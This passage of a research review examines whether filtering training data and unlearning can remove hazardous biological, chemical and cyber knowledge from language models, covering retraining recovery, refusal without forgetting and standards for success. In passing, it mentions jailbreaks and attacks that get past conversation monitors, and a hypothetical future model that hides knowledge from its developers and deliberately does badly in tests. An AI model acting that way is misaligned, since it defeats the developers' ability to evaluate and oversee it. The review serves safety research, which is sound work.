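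Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and trained some of them without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the lost performance was on a single family of viruses, the retroviruses. Retraining on the missing proteins restored performance at every model size they tried. Retraining larger models cost more, but at most about $80 even for the largest.

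### Whether developers should rely on it

Most leading AI companies use basic filtering as part of their safety work, according to Rathi and Radford. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several of them had published, they found no precise account of what the companies had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for open-weight biological models. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Given the retraining results, this is a weak argument on its own when the missing data is easy to get.

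For closed models, which run only on the developer's servers, researchers disagree about whether filtering is worthwhile. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has said that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what the company's models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Filtering more would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. The company instead favors classifiers that monitor a model's conversations, since it can update them when people find new jailbreaks. The same employee acknowledges that filtering has a rare advantage, because nobody can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, even by stealing its weights.

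A co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, speaking personally, replied that outsiders can't judge these findings without knowing how carefully Anthropic filtered, what it replaced the discarded text with, and whether it ran the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, adding extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The co-author also suggested that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and train a copy on the missing material for registered scientists, who are a small share of users.

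Others object that even if a filter worked perfectly, the model could still look up the information it removed. They argue that a developer would have to prevent this by monitoring the model or training it not to help, and that safeguards good enough to do so would make the filter unnecessary. This argument holds only if those safeguards almost never fail. O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past any monitor, and a successful attacker will get less help from a model that never learned the material.

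## How far findings about recited text apply to hazardous knowledge

Researchers' most precise measurements of what a model stores come from passages with known wording, but a developer worried about misuse wants to remove facts and skills. Whether findings from novels and planted news stories apply to facts and skills depends on what the developer wants the model to lose.

### Strings, facts and skills

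Removing a string, such as the wording of a sonnet, means the model is no better at producing those words than a model that never trained on them. It may still be able to summarize the poem. A fact has no fixed wording, so removing one means the model can't state it in any phrasing or language, or pick it out of a list. Removing a skill, such as calculating the slope of a line, means the model fails on new problems of that kind.

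Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind facts and skills. They gave two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems each. For every answer, they estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents:

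$$\text{influence}(x)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, and $H$ is the Hessian, approximated with an extension of K-FAC. The result estimates how much more probable the answer would become if the document were given more weight in training.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. Answers to mathematics problems almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence the others, and the top-ranked documents often showed a method in formulas or code. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematics problems than on factual questions.

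A developer could hope to collect many of the documents that teach a particular fact. The documents that teach a skill are harder to list because there are many, each contributes little, and most have other uses. The evidence for this covers only school-level mathematics, and the researchers could search only a small sample of the pretraining data.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) rank the targets of unlearning by how easily someone can trace them to training data. Individual documents are the easiest to trace, followed by knowledge spread over many documents, knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and capabilities that arise when a model combines several basic abilities. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning suits privacy requests, where someone can point to the data, much better than it suits controlling what a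 model can do. They base this on argument and a review of other research, not on new experiments.

A method that works on one kind of target may also fail on another. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to reduce toxic language with a variant of RMU that they designed for dangerous knowledge. Toxicity fell by 2% to 3%, compared with 6% to 24% under an objective designed for toxicity. Toxic language is a tendency rather than a fact or a skill, so the result doesn't show how findings about recited passages transfer to hazardous knowledge, but it is a reason not to assume that they do.

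### Why facts and skills might be harder to remove than passages

If researchers can't cleanly remove a passage whose exact wording they know, they might have more trouble removing knowledge that has no fixed form.

Several results fit this argument. In Huang and colleagues' tests, slightly different prompts brought back passages that had seemed lost. In Deeb and Roger's tests, retraining restored most of the accuracy on pretrained facts. The edit that removed nearly all of OLMo's recitation of memorized passages left most of its factual answers intact.

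The tests require different amounts of information, which may explain part of that difference. Suppose a model with no memory of a 50-token passage would need 3 bits of information per token to predict it. Reciting the passage then takes 150 bits, while choosing the right answer out of four takes only 2. A model's weights may therefore retain too little information to recite a page but enough to recognize a fact, so a developer who has stopped a model from reciting a text can't assume that the same method would remove a fact.

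Knowing a passage's exact wording helps researchers target it and measure the result, but that doesn't mean the passage is easier to remove from the weights than a fact or a skill. Nobody has applied the same unlearning method to a passage, a fact and a skill that one model learned from equal exposure, then compared what came back. The existing comparisons mix different models, methods and tests. Some also use recently planted material, which Chew and colleagues found models may lose more easily.

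Developers need the analogy with recited passages mainly for skills, because the retraining experiments tested facts directly and there is little direct evidence about skills. That evidence includes small models that lost arithmetic or Korean, and a 2026 comparison in which no method durably removed abilities from already trained models without damaging other abilities.

### Why rare facts might be easier to remove

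The passages that models recite are not typical of the information they store. Most appear many times in the training data, while a specialized fact in virology may appear in only a few papers. If repetition makes a memory harder to remove, removing such a fact is easier than experiments on famous novels suggest.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested how repetition affects unlearning. They trained small GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million weights on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about one detail, such as people's employers. To see what remained, they asked the questions again and had the models complete the biographies.

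After gradient ascent, the smallest model scored below 20% on the questions, both for people whose biographies it had seen often and for those whose biographies it had seen rarely. But its score for completing the frequent biographies stayed about 20 points higher than for the rare ones. Training the models to answer "I don't know" had almost no effect on their ability to complete the biographies, and they still scored at least 98% for both groups.

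Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-7B with real facts: countries' capitals, books' authors and a mixed set from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often the two names appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the training data, then compared common facts with others that were typically at least 100 times rarer. The model lost more of the rare facts for the same loss of general ability. Even when it stopped stating common facts, it could still recognize them, scoring at least 99% of its original level on a true-or-false test.

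This is good evidence that frequency affects how easily a fact disappears from a model's answers. It is weaker evidence about removal, because neither test involved retraining, and rare facts may be easier to suppress without being easier to remove. Deeb and Roger's retraining brought back both WMDP facts and the dates of major historical events, although the events are presumably much more common in ordinary text. The OLMo edit also harmed rare facts most, but it could not target a particular fact.

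The facts in these experiments were harmless, and Krishnan and colleagues did not measure how often hazardous facts occur in training data. They also found that larger models more completely stopped answering the questions but kept more of the biographies. If this trend continues in models thousands of times larger, a developer's test results would improve even as more of the information remained in the model.

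How hard something is to delete from a model depends only partly on how often the model has seen it. The random strings in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment were as frequent as the repeated stories but easier to delete, probably because they had little to do with anything else the models had learned. In the invented biographies, by contrast, people who appeared often had the same kinds of details as people who appeared rarely, so the difference between them must come from frequency.

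A rare, arbitrary fact that nothing else depends on should therefore be the easiest to remove, and some hazardous facts may be like that. Others may rarely be stated in the training text but follow from general biology, which the model has learned from millions of documents. The pessimistic argument seems stronger for skills that draw on the same general knowledge, to the extent that Ruis and colleagues' findings about mathematics apply to them.

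### Facts that a model can work out

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial when a model can still infer the deleted fact from others, as in the example of Marie Curie's family. Deep unlearning of a fact $k$ requires

$$k\notin \mathrm{Cl}(K\setminus U,\;R)$$

where $K$ is the set of facts the model knew, $U$ is the set it unlearned, $R$ is a list of rules for inference, and $\mathrm{Cl}$ stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

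If three separate pairs of facts each imply the target, a developer has to delete the target and at least one fact from every pair. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that this means working backwards from a conclusion to the premises that support it. Each premise may be harmless and useful, so the more ways there are to infer the target, the more useful knowledge the developer may have to delete.

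The definition works well for family trees, where a short list of rules covers most inferences. Scientific knowledge has no such list, and many of its connections are probabilistic. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) therefore searches an unlearned model for remaining facts related to the target, then has a strong language model try to infer the target from them. The paper argues that evaluations ignoring these connections overstate how much a model has forgotten.

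Models can sometimes make such inferences during training too. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances in its prompt. A data filter that removes every explicit statement of a fact may therefore leave enough hints for a model to infer it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns, but models have become much better at reasoning since then.

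### Facts that a user supplies

Sometimes the model doesn't need to infer the missing knowledge because the user provides it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that knows a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. Suppose a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has "big" and "striped", which it needs to understand zebras, so it can reason about tigers again if a user describes a big striped cat.

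Shumailov and colleagues point out that this would work even on a model that had never trained on anything about tigers. No unlearning method can do better than never training on the material, so they conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. Their paper contains no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues' open-book tests of filtered models later supported the argument.

The problem is less serious when the user has to supply more of the missing knowledge. A user can describe a tiger in three words, but few people could supply several textbooks' worth of knowledge, and those who could would need the model less.

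Bogen and colleagues explain that a user who already has difficult instructions may still want a model's help understanding them, or may lack one detail that is harmless on its own. Whether an answer is dangerous therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows, which no change to the model's weights can control.

Bogen and colleagues also give an example of how removing data can fail to prevent outputs. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. This excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw a recognizable Mickey because the data includes personal photographs that show the character. Removing those photographs too would be a small loss. But Bogen and colleagues note that someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from what schools teach, so the equivalent step in chemistry would be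 to remove all school chemistry, which would make a model far less useful.

### Refusing without forgetting

A model can also become much less willing to help while knowing almost as much as before. An October 2026 experiment shows this unusually clearly. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, wanted to reduce harmful answers without affecting legitimate requests on the same subjects, such as checking a security patch. The method records a model's activations on harmless requests and finds the main directions they occupy, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. It then filters every change to the weights:

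$$\Delta W_{\text{filtered}}=\Delta W\,(I-VV^\top)$$

Multiplying by $I-VV^\top$ sends any activation that lies entirely within those directions to zero, so the change has no effect on it. Under this constraint, Ronchetti used a form of gradient ascent on cybersecurity text from WMDP's forget set, changing only some of the attention weights in the last quarter of the layers.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Before | After |
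|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 17.9% | 1.5% |
| Matched harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% |
| WMDP cybersecurity questions correct | 49.3% | 48.0% |
| MMLU questions correct | 73.9% | 72.9% |

Harmful answers fell by 91.4%, but the model lost only about 5% of its margin over guessing on the WMDP questions. The harmful requests and the WMDP questions come from different datasets, so the comparison does not test the same facts in two formats. Still, Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts.

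Results from other models support this reading. SmolLM3-3B answered almost every harmful request both before and after the method was applied. Ronchetti suggests that the method makes technical answers less likely, which leads to more refusals only if the model already tends to refuse. Granite-4.2-3B's WMDP score did fall a long way, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%.

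The Qwen model's WMDP score also did not rise during 100 steps of retraining, but this is little evidence that it resisted relearning, because the score had dropped by only about one point beforehand. Fan and colleagues saw the opposite mismatch after RMU, when the model's written answers revealed knowledge that its multiple-choice scores did not reflect. A developer who reports only one kind of test could miss either problem.

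### Three standards for successful unlearning

People who disagree about whether unlearning is possible often judge it by different standards. Ronchetti's Qwen model would be a success if only its answers to harmful requests mattered, but a failure if the knowledge had to be gone.

Deeb and Roger define removal as leaving no information about the fact in the model. If a model met that standard, no jailbreak could extract the fact, including jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Removal would also protect against a future model with harmful aims of its own, which could hide knowledge from its developers but couldn't use knowledge it lacked. Retraining on related facts is a fairly good check for leftover information, even in a model that deliberately does badly in tests, because the training pushes the model to answer.

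The standard makes sense only for information that is hard to rediscover, and there will be less of that as models improve. It is also a poor fit for knowledge that a model needs for legitimate work. Barez and colleagues warn that removing knowledge of security flaws could stop a model from noticing them in code. No existing test can prove that a large model meets the standard.

**Recovery too costly to be worthwhile.** A natural threshold is the cost of teaching the same material to a comparable model that never had it:

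$$C_{\text{recover}}\ge C_{\text{learn}}$$

Once recovering the knowledge takes as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it, whatever remains in the weights saves an attacker no work. Researchers can measure both amounts of work, at least for particular retraining methods, without having to prove that every trace is gone.

But the comparison has to use the easiest attack, and testers may not have tried it. Learning may also take little effort when suitable text is easy to find, in which case a model can meet the threshold and still offer little protection. Retraining also has to be hard enough to stop everyone, since one person who succeeds can share the retrained model. According to Barez and colleagues, methods designed to make retraining harder have had serious drawbacks in efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks.

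One standard for success is that people can't get useful help with causing harm from the deployed system as a whole, including its filters, monitoring and access rules. This standard is the closest to the harm that developers want to prevent. Bogen and colleagues observe that many people who ask for unlearning actually want to control outputs, and they recommend that policymakers expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. A system can also give a security professional information that it withholds from a stranger. Barez and colleagues see unlearning as one part of a larger set of safeguards.

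The weakness of this standard is that a model can meet it while the knowledge is still in its weights, so safety depends on every other safeguard working. The standard also requires tests with people, because a model's score on a question set doesn't show how much the model would help someone with a particular level of skill.

| Standard | What a developer could honestly claim |
|---|---|
| No information left | After filtering: which material the developer left out and how much the filter probably missed. After unlearning: which tests failed to find the information |
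| Recovery too costly | The least data and computing power with which testers restored the knowledge, compared with a model that never had it |
| No useful help in deployment | How much the complete system helped test users of a stated skill level, with its current safeguards |

For an open-weight model, the difficulty of recovering the knowledge matters most in practice. Removing all of the knowledge would be better, but a developer can't verify that none is left. A developer's promise about deployment means little, because other people will deploy the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that the weights can't include filters or monitoring, so anyone who builds a product on the model would have to add their own. The developer also can't withdraw the weights if someone later finds an easier way to restore the knowledge, so an estimate of the difficulty is a claim about future attacks as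 well as present ones.

For a closed model, the most important consideration is how much the deployed model helps users with hazardous tasks, since the company controls access and can repair its safeguards when they fail. The difficulty of recovering removed knowledge becomes important if customers can fine-tune the model, or if someone steals the weights and can run it without the company's filters or monitoring.
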